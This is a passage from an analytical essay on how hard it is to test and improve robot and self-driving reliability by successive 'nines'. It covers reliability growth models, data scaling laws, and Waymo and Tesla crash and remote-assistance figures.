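These calculations assume that trials are independent, that the software stays the same and that the test conditions match those in use. A run of 1,800 blocks may contain far fewer than 1,800 independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated factory robots work without resets, warns that each job depends on the state left by earlier ones, so researchers should treat the whole run as the unit of analysis or allow for the dependence. If a smeared lens ruins one day in ten, testing more blocks on a good day will not reveal it. Showing that fewer than one day in ten is bad takes 29 good days in a row.

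Similarly, a claim about unseen objects should be judged by the number of objects in the test, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out. A robot that handles 20 new objects 50 times each without a failure has 1,000 clean trials, but it could still fail on as many as 14 percent of all such objects.

Small changes at a site can matter more than the differences between models. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, GR00T's completion rate differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and a bin were on the same side or opposite sides. A customer's factory will differ from the test station in many more ways, so a thousand trials without a failure at the station may be weak evidence of reliability in the factory.

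A software update can make a long test out of date before it finishes. In *π∗0.6*, each round of training for box assembly used 600 autonomous trials and 360 in which people could intervene. Even if all 600 had succeeded, they would have shown a failure rate below 0.5 percent for a model that the researchers were about to replace. Generalist announced GEN-1.5 four months after GEN-1, and the 1,800 blocks are not a test of the newer model. A developer with one test robot and a 30-second task needs ten days to show four nines, so weekly updates would interrupt every test.

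Old evidence still has some value. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion for safety engineers, one contributor agreed that conditions normally change but defended the calculation as a best case. A safety claim that lacks support even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic. The contributor also recommended asking how much failure-free driving adds to the claims a developer could already make.

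That approach can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to test an update. Suppose engineers think an update has a 95 percent chance of leaving the failure rate at 0.1 percent and a 5 percent chance of raising it to 2 percent. After 100 trials without a failure, the chance that the update raised the rate drops below 1 percent. But if the possible increase is only to 0.2 percent, 100 trials without a failure reduce that chance only from 5 to 4.5 percent.

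### Cheaper evidence

Developers can learn faster by counting milder failures. In RAND's table, showing that self-driving cars crash no more often than human drivers takes 1.6 million miles without a crash, less than a hundredth of the distance needed to show the same for deaths. A robot maker could similarly count slipped grasps to estimate how often the robot will break a glass.

Estimating severe failures from mild ones works only if the ratio between them is known and stays the same. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, but a self-driving car could avoid most minor collisions and still be poor at avoiding the rare deadly ones. The method extrapolates to a range with little data, as does estimating a 99 percent horizon from results near 50 percent. Mild failures also often go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give human drivers 190 reported crashes per 100 million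 miles, or 382 after correcting for missing reports. A self-driving car with 250 would look worse than human drivers if compared with the reported figure and better if compared with the corrected one.

Simulation can supply 30,000 trials cheaply, and it can make rare hazards common. If testers make wet glasses 100 times more common than in real kitchens, they can count each resulting failure as one hundredth of a failure. But *Physical AI* cautions that the results depend on how the simulator models motion and disturbances, and simulators handle wet or transparent surfaces badly. The survey cites one simulator whose scores had a correlation of 0.92 with real success rates across six versions of robot control software. This correlation is good evidence that the simulator can rank the versions, but it can't confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000.

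The remaining option is to collect the trials during real use, starting where failures do little harm, although the public bears part of the risk in the meantime. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programs and regulations that change as evidence comes in. For example, after 27.5 million miles without a death, the upper bound on a fleet's death rate is still ten times the human rate, so a regulator might allow a modest expansion but not a national one.

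For factory robots, the risk is often small. Ten robots with a 30-second cycle make 30,000 attempts in 25 hours, while attendants clear the failures. A laundry robot that does one load a day would need a thousand homes and a month to make as many attempts. Those homes would provide more varied evidence than a test laboratory, but the customers would have to deal with the failures.

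## What each further nine costs

Demonstrating each further nine takes ten times as many trials as the one before, but the number of trials doesn't measure how hard that nine is to achieve. Kelly reports two rules of thumb for the effort in The Technium. Either every nine takes the same effort, as Karpathy told Patel, or each takes ten times as much as the one before. The two rules lead to very different budgets.

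Kelly puts Waymo's spending so far at about $25 billion. Suppose that money bought three nines. If each nine costs the same, another $25 billion would buy three more. If each nine costs ten times as much as the last, it would buy only about 0.3 of a nine, which halves the failure rate. Kelly gives no measurements to support either rule.

### Fixing the commonest causes first

Engineers usually make a machine more reliable by running it, tracing each failure to its cause, changing the design and running it again. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council study of American weapons development, explains that the early fixes tend to help most. The most common causes of failure usually show up first, and removing them prevents the most failures. How fast the gains shrink after that depends on how common the remaining causes are.

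Suppose a robot fails on 10 percent of attempts, the most common cause ruins 5 percent of attempts, and each further cause is half as common as the one before. Fixing the most common remaining cause then halves the failure rate. Each further nine requires a tenfold reduction in failures, so it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, fixes, however reliable the robot already is. At one month per fix, each nine takes a little over three months.

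Now suppose the causes have a long tail, with the frequency of the i-th cause proportional to 1/i². The second cause is a quarter as common as the first and the tenth is a hundredth as common, but the 100th is 98 percent as common as the 99th. After k fixes, the remaining failure rate is roughly proportional to 1/k, so cutting it tenfold takes ten times as many fixes, which is Kelly's harsher rule.

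Later nines can take fewer fixes than earlier ones. If 100 causes of failure each spoil 0.1 percent of attempts, engineers must remove 90 of them to reach the second nine, nine more to reach the third and the last one to reach the fourth.

| Failure rate falls | 100 equally common causes | Each cause half as common as the last | Causes proportional to 1/i² |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 1% | 90 fixes, 2,300 attempts | 4 fixes, 140 attempts | 6 fixes, 480 attempts |
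| From 1% to 0.1% | 9 fixes, 2,300 attempts | 3 fixes, 1,300 attempts | 55 fixes, 47,000 attempts |
| From 0.1% to 0.01% | 1 fix, 2,300 attempts | 3 fixes, 13,000 attempts | about 550 fixes, 4.7 million attempts |

*Fixes are whole numbers, made commonest first. Attempts are the approximate number needed if engineers completely remove each cause the first time it appears.*

The attempts matter because nobody can fix a cause of failure that hasn't appeared yet. When each cause is half as common as the last, every nine takes about the same number of fixes as the one before but ten times as many attempts. With the long tail, it takes ten times as many fixes and 100 times as many attempts. Whether "each nine takes the same work" is true depends on how common the causes are and on whether work means fixes or attempts.

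A developer can't easily tell these patterns apart early on. The most common cause accounts for 50 percent of failures in the halving pattern and 61 percent in the long-tailed one. But after ten fixes, about 0.1 percent of the original failures remain in the halving pattern, compared with 6 percent in the long-tailed one.

Robot developers sometimes find one dominant cause of failure. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a comparison of four robot control models on a low-cost arm, two of the models often failed to start moving. This problem disappeared in one of them after the researchers cut an idle stretch from the start of the training demonstrations. An arm that never started moving was also the most common failure in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), which covered 930 trials. An easy fix for the most common cause is little evidence of how hard the rarer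 ones will be to fix.

### How failure rates fall with test time

Engineers have measured the effect of repeated testing and fixing for more than sixty years. In the early 1960s J. T. Duane of General Electric studied five types of system, which included hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to *Reliability Growth Models*. Duane found that the total number of failures divided by the total test time T fell roughly as a power law:

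failures / T = K × T^(−α)

K sets the starting failure rate, and α, the growth rate, sets how fast it falls. The current failure rate is (1 − α) times this running average, so both fall by the same proportion. Cutting them tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times the cumulative test time, or 100 times if α is 0.5.

The long-tailed example behaves this way. After T attempts, engineers have seen most causes of failure more common than 1 in T. If the frequency of the i-th most common cause falls as 1/i², they have seen roughly the first √T causes, and the frequencies of the rest add up to about 1/√T. More generally, if frequencies fall as 1/iˢ, the remaining failure rate falls as 1/T^α, with α = 1 − 1/s. In the halving pattern, α approaches 1, and each nine takes ten times the test time of the one before.

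To estimate α, Duane's method plots the running average against test time, both on logarithmic scales, and fits a straight line by least squares. The downward slope is α. Larry Crow of the US Army later treated failures as random events with an underlying rate that follows the same curve, in what engineers call the Crow-AMSAA model. It chooses the α that makes the observed failure times most likely. For n failures at times t₁ to tₙ in a test of fixed length T, the formula is

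α = 1 − n / [ln(T/t₁) + … + ln(T/tₙ)]

If a 500-hour test has failures at 10, 40, 90, 200 and 400 hours, the natural logarithms of 500 divided by each failure time add up to 9.29, so α is 1 − 5/9.29, or 0.46.

Duane thought α could be taken as 0.5 for everything. The US military's handbook, *MIL-HDBK-189C*, calls this unrealistic. For past systems with use measured in hours or miles, it gives a mean of 0.34 and a range of 0.23 to 0.53. Missiles, which either work or fail on a single use, had a higher α, with a median of 0.47. At 0.34, each further nine takes about 870 times the cumulative test time. If the causes alone determined α, they would fall as about 1/i^1.5, an even longer tail than in the example.

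But the slope also reflects how well and how soon engineers fix what they find, and even a good fit can mislead. In *Reliability Growth Prediction*, Oates, Gibson and McLain (1986) fitted Duane's curve to tests of 30 items of aircraft electronics. Where the fit was good and failures were reasonably numerous, the slope α ranged from 0.097 to 0.644. No combination of equipment and development characteristics that they tried explained more than half of this variation, but the time of the first failure and the total length of the test together explained 87 percent.

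Oates and colleagues also showed how a few early breakdowns can make reliability appear to grow. Suppose a machine fails five times in its first 100 hours because of bad parts, and then exactly once every 100 hours. Its reliability is constant once the bad parts are gone, but the running average keeps improving. They put the slope of that average at 0.43, though a least-squares line through their ten points gives 0.54.

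The choice of starting time for the growth curve can change the predicted time between failures tenfold, which is equivalent to one nine. In another of their examples, a system starts at 10 hours between failures and undergoes 2,000 hours of testing with α = 0.5. The running average reaches 447 hours between failures if the curve starts at one hour, and 45 if it starts at 100 hours. A robot maker with years of informal laboratory trials would have the same problem deciding when the test began.

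The curve can't continue forever either. Jones (2022), in *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, gives 0.2 to 0.6 as the usual range for α but notes that reliability normally stops improving at some constant failure rate, because some causes are too rare to find or impossible to correct. A rival model from IBM includes this constant rate. It assumes that the removable failures decline exponentially, as they do with 100 equally common causes, so each tenfold cut in them takes the same test time. Once the removable failures are rarer than the rest, more testing barely lowers the overall failure rate.

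The military handbook estimates that a fix typically removes only about 70 percent of the failures from the cause it addresses. If engineers address the causes of 95 percent of failures, the time between failures can rise to at most 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.7), or about three times its starting value. That is only about half a nine, unless they return to the same causes or redesign the machine. In the handbook's historical figures, systems began formal testing at 15 to 47 percent of their mature time between failures, with a mean of 30 percent. The typical gain was therefore also about half a nine, and even the largest was less than one.

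### How equal time and rising effort fit together

Duane's curve can be compatible with the march of nines, even though it requires a huge increase in testing for each nine, because it measures progress against total use, which can grow quickly. Suppose a company's fleet doubles every year, and its cumulative running time, or exposure, doubles with it. At α = 0.5, each nine needs 100 times the exposure of the one before, which takes about 6.6 doublings. Each nine therefore takes about 6.6 years, whether it is the second or the fifth.

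If exposure multiplies by g every year, the time per nine is

years = log 10 / (α × log g)

| Growth rate α | Exposure needed for one more nine | Years per nine if exposure doubles yearly | Years per nine if exposure grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 22,000 times | 14 | 4.3 |
| 0.34 | 870 times | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 6.6 | 2 |
| 0.64 | 37 times | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 10 times | 3.3 | 1 |

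If the number of test robots stays fixed and α is 0.5, robots that reach one nine after a month reach the second after 100 months and the third after about 830 years. The military handbook describes how planners can redraw a growth curve against calendar time, using the amount of testing they expect to have completed by each date. If testing grows exponentially, the redrawn curve adds nines at a steady pace.

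Both of Kelly's rules can therefore describe the same project. With the long tail of causes and a fleet that doubles yearly, each nine takes as many years as the last, but ten times as many fixes and 100 times as much operation. An engineer would say that each nine took equal work if judging by years, or ten times as much if judging by fixes. At α = 0.5, Karpathy's rough pace at Tesla of a nine every 20 to 30 months would require exposure to grow by a factor of 6 to 16 a year, unless something else was also driving progress.

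The financial cost depends on who pays for the robots' operating time. Robots doing paid work can collect failures for little extra, whereas a company that pays for every test hour faces a bill a hundred times larger for each further nine. Engineers also have to make ten times as many fixes in the same time, which takes more people or better tools. A fleet of 100 robots would have to grow to 10,000 for the next nine and a million for the one after. Such growth has limits, and when it slows, each further nine takes longer to reach.

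More exposure also helps only if the developer learns from it. *ARMADA* (2025) had robots work with human help, then retrained them on data from that work. After two rounds, the human intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method.

### Learned robots and more data

Developers of learned control models often add training data instead of fixing causes of failure one at a time. Failure rates tend to follow a power law in the amount of data, too. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reviewed 327 papers and fitted a curve to each experiment that had at least three amounts of data. For *The Curse of Precision* (2026), Xu, Xu and colleagues trained more than 100 models in simulation on precise tasks such as putting a peg in a hole. With an exponent of 0.5, each further nine again requires 100 times the data.

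| Setting | Exponent | Data needed for one more nine |
|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson: mean of 131 experiments | 0.276 | 4,200 times |
| Real robots only | 0.357 | 630 times |
| Tasks seen in training | 0.389 | 370 times |
| Tasks not seen in training | 0.155 | 2.8 million times |
| Xu and colleagues: peg with 10 mm of clearance | 0.72 | 25 times |
| Peg with 4 mm of clearance | 0.19 | 180,000 times |

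These multiples are extrapolations. The best success rate in the experiments that Sartor and Thompson collected averaged only 67 percent, so most of the evidence comes from success rates below 90 percent. Their averages also leave out experiments in which extra data didn't help, and the multiples ignore the floor in their formula. As *Physical AI* points out, an exponent fitted to success rates from a few dozen or a few hundred real trials is very uncertain.

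On most of these tasks, though, the exponents are too low for more data alone to be a practical way to reach several nines. Xu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.06 for stacking two blocks 8 mm wide. With that exponent, adding one nine would take more than 10¹⁶ times as much data.

More training data can raise success in unfamiliar scenes while barely changing it in familiar ones. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of video of people handling objects, then on the same set of robot demonstrations, and tested them on 50 simulated tasks. In one version of the system, success in familiar scenes stayed between 87 and 89 percent as the amount of video increased 500-fold. With new backgrounds and table surfaces, success rose from 49.1 to 73.2 percent, a gain of about 0.28 of a nine.

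Ma and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for new scenes, so each tenfold increase in video adds the same number of percentage points. If success kept rising from the last result at the average pace, it would reach 100 percent at about 50 million hours of video. A power law through the first and last results would reach only 87 percent at that point. The line must bend eventually, because success can't exceed 100 percent, but results between 49 and 73 percent don't show where.

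Adding varied data helps more than adding similar data. *Physical AI* cites a study in which extra demonstrations in places the robot had already seen stopped helping beyond a certain number, while new places and objects continued to help. Ma and colleagues also found a steeper improvement when the variety of tasks and scenes grew along with the hours of video. But their two series ended with the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper slope mostly reflects worse results at the start, when there was little variety.

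Sometimes more data doesn't help. In *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), which trained several control models on single tasks, success often failed to rise steadily with the number of demonstrations and sometimes fell. Errors measured without a robot can fail to reveal this. *EgoScale* (2026) found that error in predicting human movements fell very regularly as the amount of video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and that real-robot performance improved as this error fell. But *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* found that such errors predicted real-robot performance poorly, because recordings of people completing a task never show an arm that fails to start.

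These exponents can't be put straight into the formula for a growing fleet. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that most robot scaling laws describe training before deployment, not robots that keep learning at work. Data from working robots could be more useful than data collected before deployment, because it includes the failures that still occur, or less useful, if most of it shows the same easy successes.

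### Cutting many causes at once

Kelly argues that each further nine always requires a new way of working, such as more monitoring or spare equipment. In the model of separate causes, a better sensor or training method can make hundreds of causes of failure rarer at once. If it makes every cause ten times rarer, it adds a nine, no matter how many rare causes there are.

Xu and colleagues estimated the smallest clearance their robot could learn to handle, however many demonstrations it had. For the peg, the limit was 2.35 mm with a camera on the robot's wrist and 3.85 mm without one. By that estimate, without the wrist camera, the robot could not learn to insert a peg with 3 mm of clearance, no matter how much data it had.

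Better demonstrations lowered the limit further, to 1.27 mm. The program that produced the original demonstrations realigned the peg before inserting it and succeeded about 98 percent of the time at 5 mm. Its replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers kept only the successful attempts. These were easier to learn from because the original program's adjustments had made it unclear from the images what the robot should do next.

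Average success rose from 64 percent with GEN-0 to 99 percent with GEN-1 five months later. That gain of about 1.6 nines also looks too large to come from data alone. At Sartor and Thompson's average exponent for real robots, it would take about 23,000 times as much data. Generalist credits more data and computing power, new training methods (including learning from the robot's own experience), and changes to how the model runs. It doesn't separate their effects in its announcement.

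Adding spare parts is the one case where equal cost per nine follows from the arithmetic. If a camera fails on 1 percent of attempts and the robot needs only one of its two cameras to work, both fail on 0.01 percent of attempts, provided the failures are independent. The second camera costs the same as the first and adds the same two nines. But if a tenth of each camera's failures come from a shared cause, such as darkness, both fail on 0.11 percent of attempts, and a third camera barely lowers that rate.

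### How nines disappear

A system can also lose nines when it moves to a new environment, even if it still works as well as before in the old one. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and improve in the cold and then test in the heat. It has fewer faults than before, but it may fail more often because the heat exposes different ones. The military handbook tells planners to start a new growth curve when a new environment introduces new causes of failure.

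A new source of failure increases a robot's failure rate proportionally more if the robot was more reliable to begin with. Suppose a new site has glossy packaging that spoils 0.9 percent of attempts. A robot with a 90 percent success rate drops to about 89 percent, which its owner might not notice, while one with a 99.9 percent success rate drops to 99 percent and needs help ten times as often. If a robot maker enters new sites faster than its engineers can solve the problems specific to them, the fleet's average reliability can fall even while every existing site improves.

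Software changes carry a similar risk, since a fix can introduce a new fault. Suppose one update in 20 introduces a fault that spoils 0.5 percent of attempts. On average, each update adds 0.025 percentage points to the failure rate. This matters little while each fix removes a cause of failure that spoils 0.3 percent of attempts. Near four nines, where a typical fix might remove 0.01 percent, the average update does more harm than good unless testing catches the faults before release. The developer needs to run about 600 trials of every update, even a small one, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that spoils 0.5 percent of attempts at least once.

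## What the record of self-driving cars shows

Driving is the longest test of the argument so far. A Carnegie Mellon truck drove itself in 1986, and Google started its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. By about 2014, if Karpathy's memory is right, the project could give a visitor a perfect ride around Palo Alto. It opened its first driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's article *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That was about six years after the perfect ride and 34 years after the Carnegie Mellon truck.

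Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver from 2021 through 2024. They drove about as many in the second quarter of 2026 alone, which brought Waymo's total to 271.3 million. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that by November the company was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas.

Most of Waymo's early rivals never got that far. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and General Motors gave up on its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo's dates are therefore those of the most successful company. A typical company ran out of money or quit before its cars reached the later nines.

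### Miles between takeovers

To tell whether nines arrive at an even pace, we need a failure rate measured the same way for many years, as well as dates. For a long time, the usual measure was the disengagement rate, which is how often a test driver takes over from the self-driving system or the system hands control back.

Waymo reported to California that its cars had 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015 and 0.2 in 2016. Those rates are 3.1 and 3.7 nines per mile, a gain of 0.6 nines in one year. At that pace, a full nine would take 20 months, which is the fast end of Karpathy's estimate for Tesla.

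Two data points don't make a trend, though, and disengagements are a poor measure of failure. A nervous test driver takes over in situations where a relaxed one would let the car continue and it would have managed. A company can lower its rate by testing on quieter roads, or raise it by moving the same software to a harder city. Every takeover counts the same, whether the car was about to hit a cyclist or had stopped at a green light. The data also end when the car starts operating without a test driver, because nobody is left to take over.

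METR looked for a trend in self-driving to compare with its software tasks. It noted that Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but found the claim hard to interpret and the necessary data unpublished. So it used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which drives the car while the owner watches and stays ready to take over.

The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys of owners with records from two independent apps. METR dropped software versions with few city or highway miles and weighted the rest as if owners had driven equal distances in cities and on highways. It converted miles into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, which average 40 over equal distances. At that speed, a version that averaged 400 miles between disengagements would average ten hours between them. If the hourly risk of disengagement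 is constant, multiplying the ten hours by ln 2, or about 0.69, gives a 50% horizon of about seven hours.

By this measure, Tesla's horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year up to July 2025. A tenfold improvement takes 3.3 doublings, so at that rate each nine takes about 5.5 years, more than twice Karpathy's rough figure of 20 to 30 months. Tesla's horizon also grew far more slowly than the horizons of the software agents in METR's study, which doubled every seven months.

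METR found no sign that progress was slower than exponential in any of its domains, including driving. For Tesla, this mildly supports the march of nines, at least when measured in years per nine. But Tesla also had more cars and computing power each year, so the work per nine may have grown.

METR warns that owners may also skew the result by using the system only where they know it works, which would make every version look better than it is. This distorts the trend only if the habit changes. For example, if owners try harder roads as they come to trust the system, the software has improved faster than the tracker shows. METR considered it a bigger limitation that the trend covers Tesla, when Waymo was probably far ahead.

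### Counting injuries instead

Crashes are the best public measure of reliability for cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares its injury crashes with those of human drivers in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 estimated for human drivers.

The Waymo count includes any crash reported to the federal safety regulator in which someone was allegedly injured, regardless of fault. The human rate comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, and covers passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts this rate to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of human injury crashes that are never reported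 to the police.

Without the second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, nines per mile | Human drivers, nines per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any airbag opens | 0.29 | 1.61 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

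Waymo is about three quarters of a nine better than human drivers on injuries and 1.3 nines better on serious injuries. The second figure is less certain because it is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Human drivers in these cities injure people almost four times as often as Kelly's figure of one collision per million miles. Waymo would have to cut its injury rate to about 1/67 of its present level to reach Musk's target of eight nines per mile without an injury.

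An independent study by IIHS found a similar overall result. It sorted 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and kept the roughly 22 percent that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower. For injury crashes, IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

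The two analyses disagree more about individual cities. Waymo reports its largest advantage in San Francisco, with 90 percent fewer injury crashes, while the institute found only 35 percent fewer reportable crashes there. Part of the gap must come from comparing different kinds of crash. Waymo's weighting may also contribute, because it puts the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, more than three times the rate in Phoenix. The injury rate for Waymo's cars barely differs between the two cities.

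Waymo is the only company that can be placed on this scale. The institute points out that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and its competitors don't, so no one can calculate their crash rates per mile.

Waymo's record shows little progress toward another nine relative to human drivers. *From the road* (2026), a March post by Waymo, reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes over 170 million miles. The figure was still 82 percent after 220.6 million miles and after 271.3 million. These figures are cumulative, so they change slowly, but another nine in the latest 100 million miles would have raised the reduction to about 88 percent.

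The mix of remaining crashes suggests why. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. The institute found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers do but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often, so most of the 88 crashes were probably the other driver's mistake.

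Rear-end crashes make up about half of the roughly 182 injury crashes in Waymo's count. If Waymo eliminated every other kind and the number of rear-end crashes stayed the same, its cars would still have only 91 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, about one nine better. A car can brake more gently or leave itself more room, but it can't stop the driver behind from looking at a phone. These crashes are the constant failure rate that Jones described in reliability growth, except that other drivers cause most of them.

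### Tesla's first unsupervised miles

Tesla began running some of its robotaxis in Austin without a safety monitor around the end of 2025. On its earnings call for the second quarter, Tesla (2026) reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities with "zero notable incidents". Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI, called the safety record impeccable and said the only reports involved others hitting stationary Teslas.

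At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, a fleet would average 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, with about a one in four chance of having none. So even if no Tesla was in an injury crash, the cars could be no safer than human drivers. Tesla also didn't define "notable", and Waymo's figures include crashes in which somebody else hit a stationary car in traffic.

Larger samples may come quickly. Musk said on the same call that miles driven were growing by more than 10 percent a week. If that pace continued, the total would grow tenfold in about six months and match Waymo's June figure in about 16 months. A small fleet can grow this fast for a while by adding cars, and the growth rate doesn't measure how often the cars fail.

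### Construction zones

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Potter describes a widely shared video in which a Waymo tries to get past police holding back traffic.

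The department called the repeated entries into work zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where they had been available, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*. City rides continued.

The ban doesn't contradict the injury figures, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets and can't reveal a problem on freeways. Even on the same roads, a car could have a very good injury record and still do badly at a rare task. Suppose a robotaxi comes upon a closed lane once every 10,000 freeway miles and drives into one closure in 100. It makes that mistake once in a million miles, which is six nines per mile but only two nines per closure, and the rate per closure is what matters to the people working in the closed lane.

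The Burlingame closure also shows how failures can cluster. Human drivers make different mistakes, so a closure that confuses one driver will usually be clear to the next. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one may mislead all of them. If three cars fail at one site, an engineer has evidence of only one gap in the software, even though three cars have driven in among the workers.

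Waymo had also already tried to fix the problem. The department said the entries continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps that followed similar incidents on 18 May. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) adds that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. Fixes often remove only part of a problem, and problems in construction zones may be harder to fix than most because each crew sets out its cones differently and the layout can change overnight.

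Waymo is likely to keep meeting such cases. Its cars drive four million miles a week, so they encounter a once-in-a-million-miles situation about four times a week. A human driver covering 10,000 miles a year would meet one once a century on average. The company learns about rare events much sooner than any individual could, but it also has to handle them in public.

### People in the loop

A driverless car may have an excellent safety record and still depend on people for advice when it stops. Karpathy told Patel that empty driver's seats are "a little bit deceiving" because remote centers support the cars. In Karpathy's view, the companies haven't removed the person but have "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". Karpathy admitted not knowing the full extent of this help.

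Kelly makes the stronger claim in The Technium that today's cars would probably be less safe than human drivers without remote staff, though Kelly adds that "we don't know". Kelly describes a progression in which each car with two nines needs its own remote minder, six cars with three nines share one, and tens of thousands of cars with many more nines need only a few people. Kelly places Waymo at the first stage.

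The numbers Waymo has since published don't fit that placement. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. But not every vehicle is on the road at once. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, so if its cars averaged 20 miles per hour including stops, about 1,200 would have been driving at a typical moment, or 17 for each assistant.

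Waymo described what its remote assistants do in a letter to Senator Ed Markey, who was investigating the industry's remote staff. In the letter, quoted by Futurism, Waymo said that assistants respond to requests from the car and give advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". About half of them work in the Philippines. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, a Reuters report, Waymo said that none of them drives a car remotely. Some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at two miles per hour, but Waymo said this had happened only in training.

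If the letter is accurate, Waymo's assistants advise the cars but don't drive them. Advice is still an intervention if the car can't continue without it, though, and the staffing figures are consistent with a wide range of intervention rates. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 11 seconds of staff time for each mile the fleet drives, or nearly two minutes per ride. If each request took a minute and the assistants were always busy, the cars would request help about every six miles, which is less than one nine of reliability per mile. If the assistants were busy a tenth of the time, the requests would come about every 57 miles, which is nearly two nines.

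A direct count of how often people intervene would settle the question. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, for that number. Markey later called on the companies to be honest about how much they rely on human help and asked the federal safety regulator to investigate.

Remote staff make self-driving cars seem more independent than they are. A car that needs advice every 50 miles has fewer than two nines of reliability per mile at working alone, whatever its injury record. The case that the staff also hide poor safety is weaker. Waymo's 82 percent figure describes the cars and the staff together, and their combined safety is what matters to a pedestrian. A car that got no answer could often stay where it was, blocking the street rather than hitting someone. A stopped car can still cause a crash or delay an ambulance, so removing the staff would probably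 make the cars somewhat less safe, but not necessarily worse than human drivers.

Remote help is also limited because the car must detect that it needs advice, as the freeway incidents illustrate. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it won't request help, so adding more remote assistants won't prevent the error.

Kelly expects Waymo to need at least another decade and $25 billion more before one person can look after 100,000 cars. Reaching that ratio from 43 cars per assistant means reducing the need for help by a factor of about 2,300, or 3.4 nines. Those nines would take six to eight years at Karpathy's pace and nearly 19 at the pace METR found for Tesla. Kelly's decade lies between the two, but neither pace comes from Waymo or measures requests for advice.

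Kelly also doubts that even a third of the vehicles on the road will drive with no humans in the loop before 2036. That may well be right, but the timing depends on more than reliability, because people keep their cars for years, factories have to build the replacements, and regulators have to allow them. A driverless service can also be useful without reaching Kelly's ratio. With one assistant on duty for every 43 cars, the assistants' wages per ride are already small, and the next nine alone would bring most of the possible saving.

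### Is there a shortcut?

Waymo may have taken so long because self-driving is inherently slow to develop, or only because it relied on the methods of the 2010s. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that newer methods will be faster. They are developing end-to-end systems, in which one neural network takes in raw sensor data and outputs driving commands. If a general model can learn to drive from enough examples, a latecomer might reach its first several nines almost immediately.

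Waymo argued against this in August 2026. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* defends using detailed maps and combining cameras and radar with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It accepts that a few large models work better than many small ones, but rejects a pure end-to-end system because engineers can't easily tell how such a system reaches its decisions. Waymo adds a separate layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it.

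The checking layer, like a spare camera, adds fewer nines if it shares the main system's blind spots. If both classify a blocked lane as open, the checking layer will not catch the error.

Tesla's approach is to improve a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver. In the post, Waymo calls this a "false summit", because a supervising driver smooths over difficult situations without noticing. A driver who eases off the accelerator before a confusing junction may prevent a failure, which then never appears in the disengagement count. If so, the trend METR measured could continue for years and still not show how the cars would perform without a driver.

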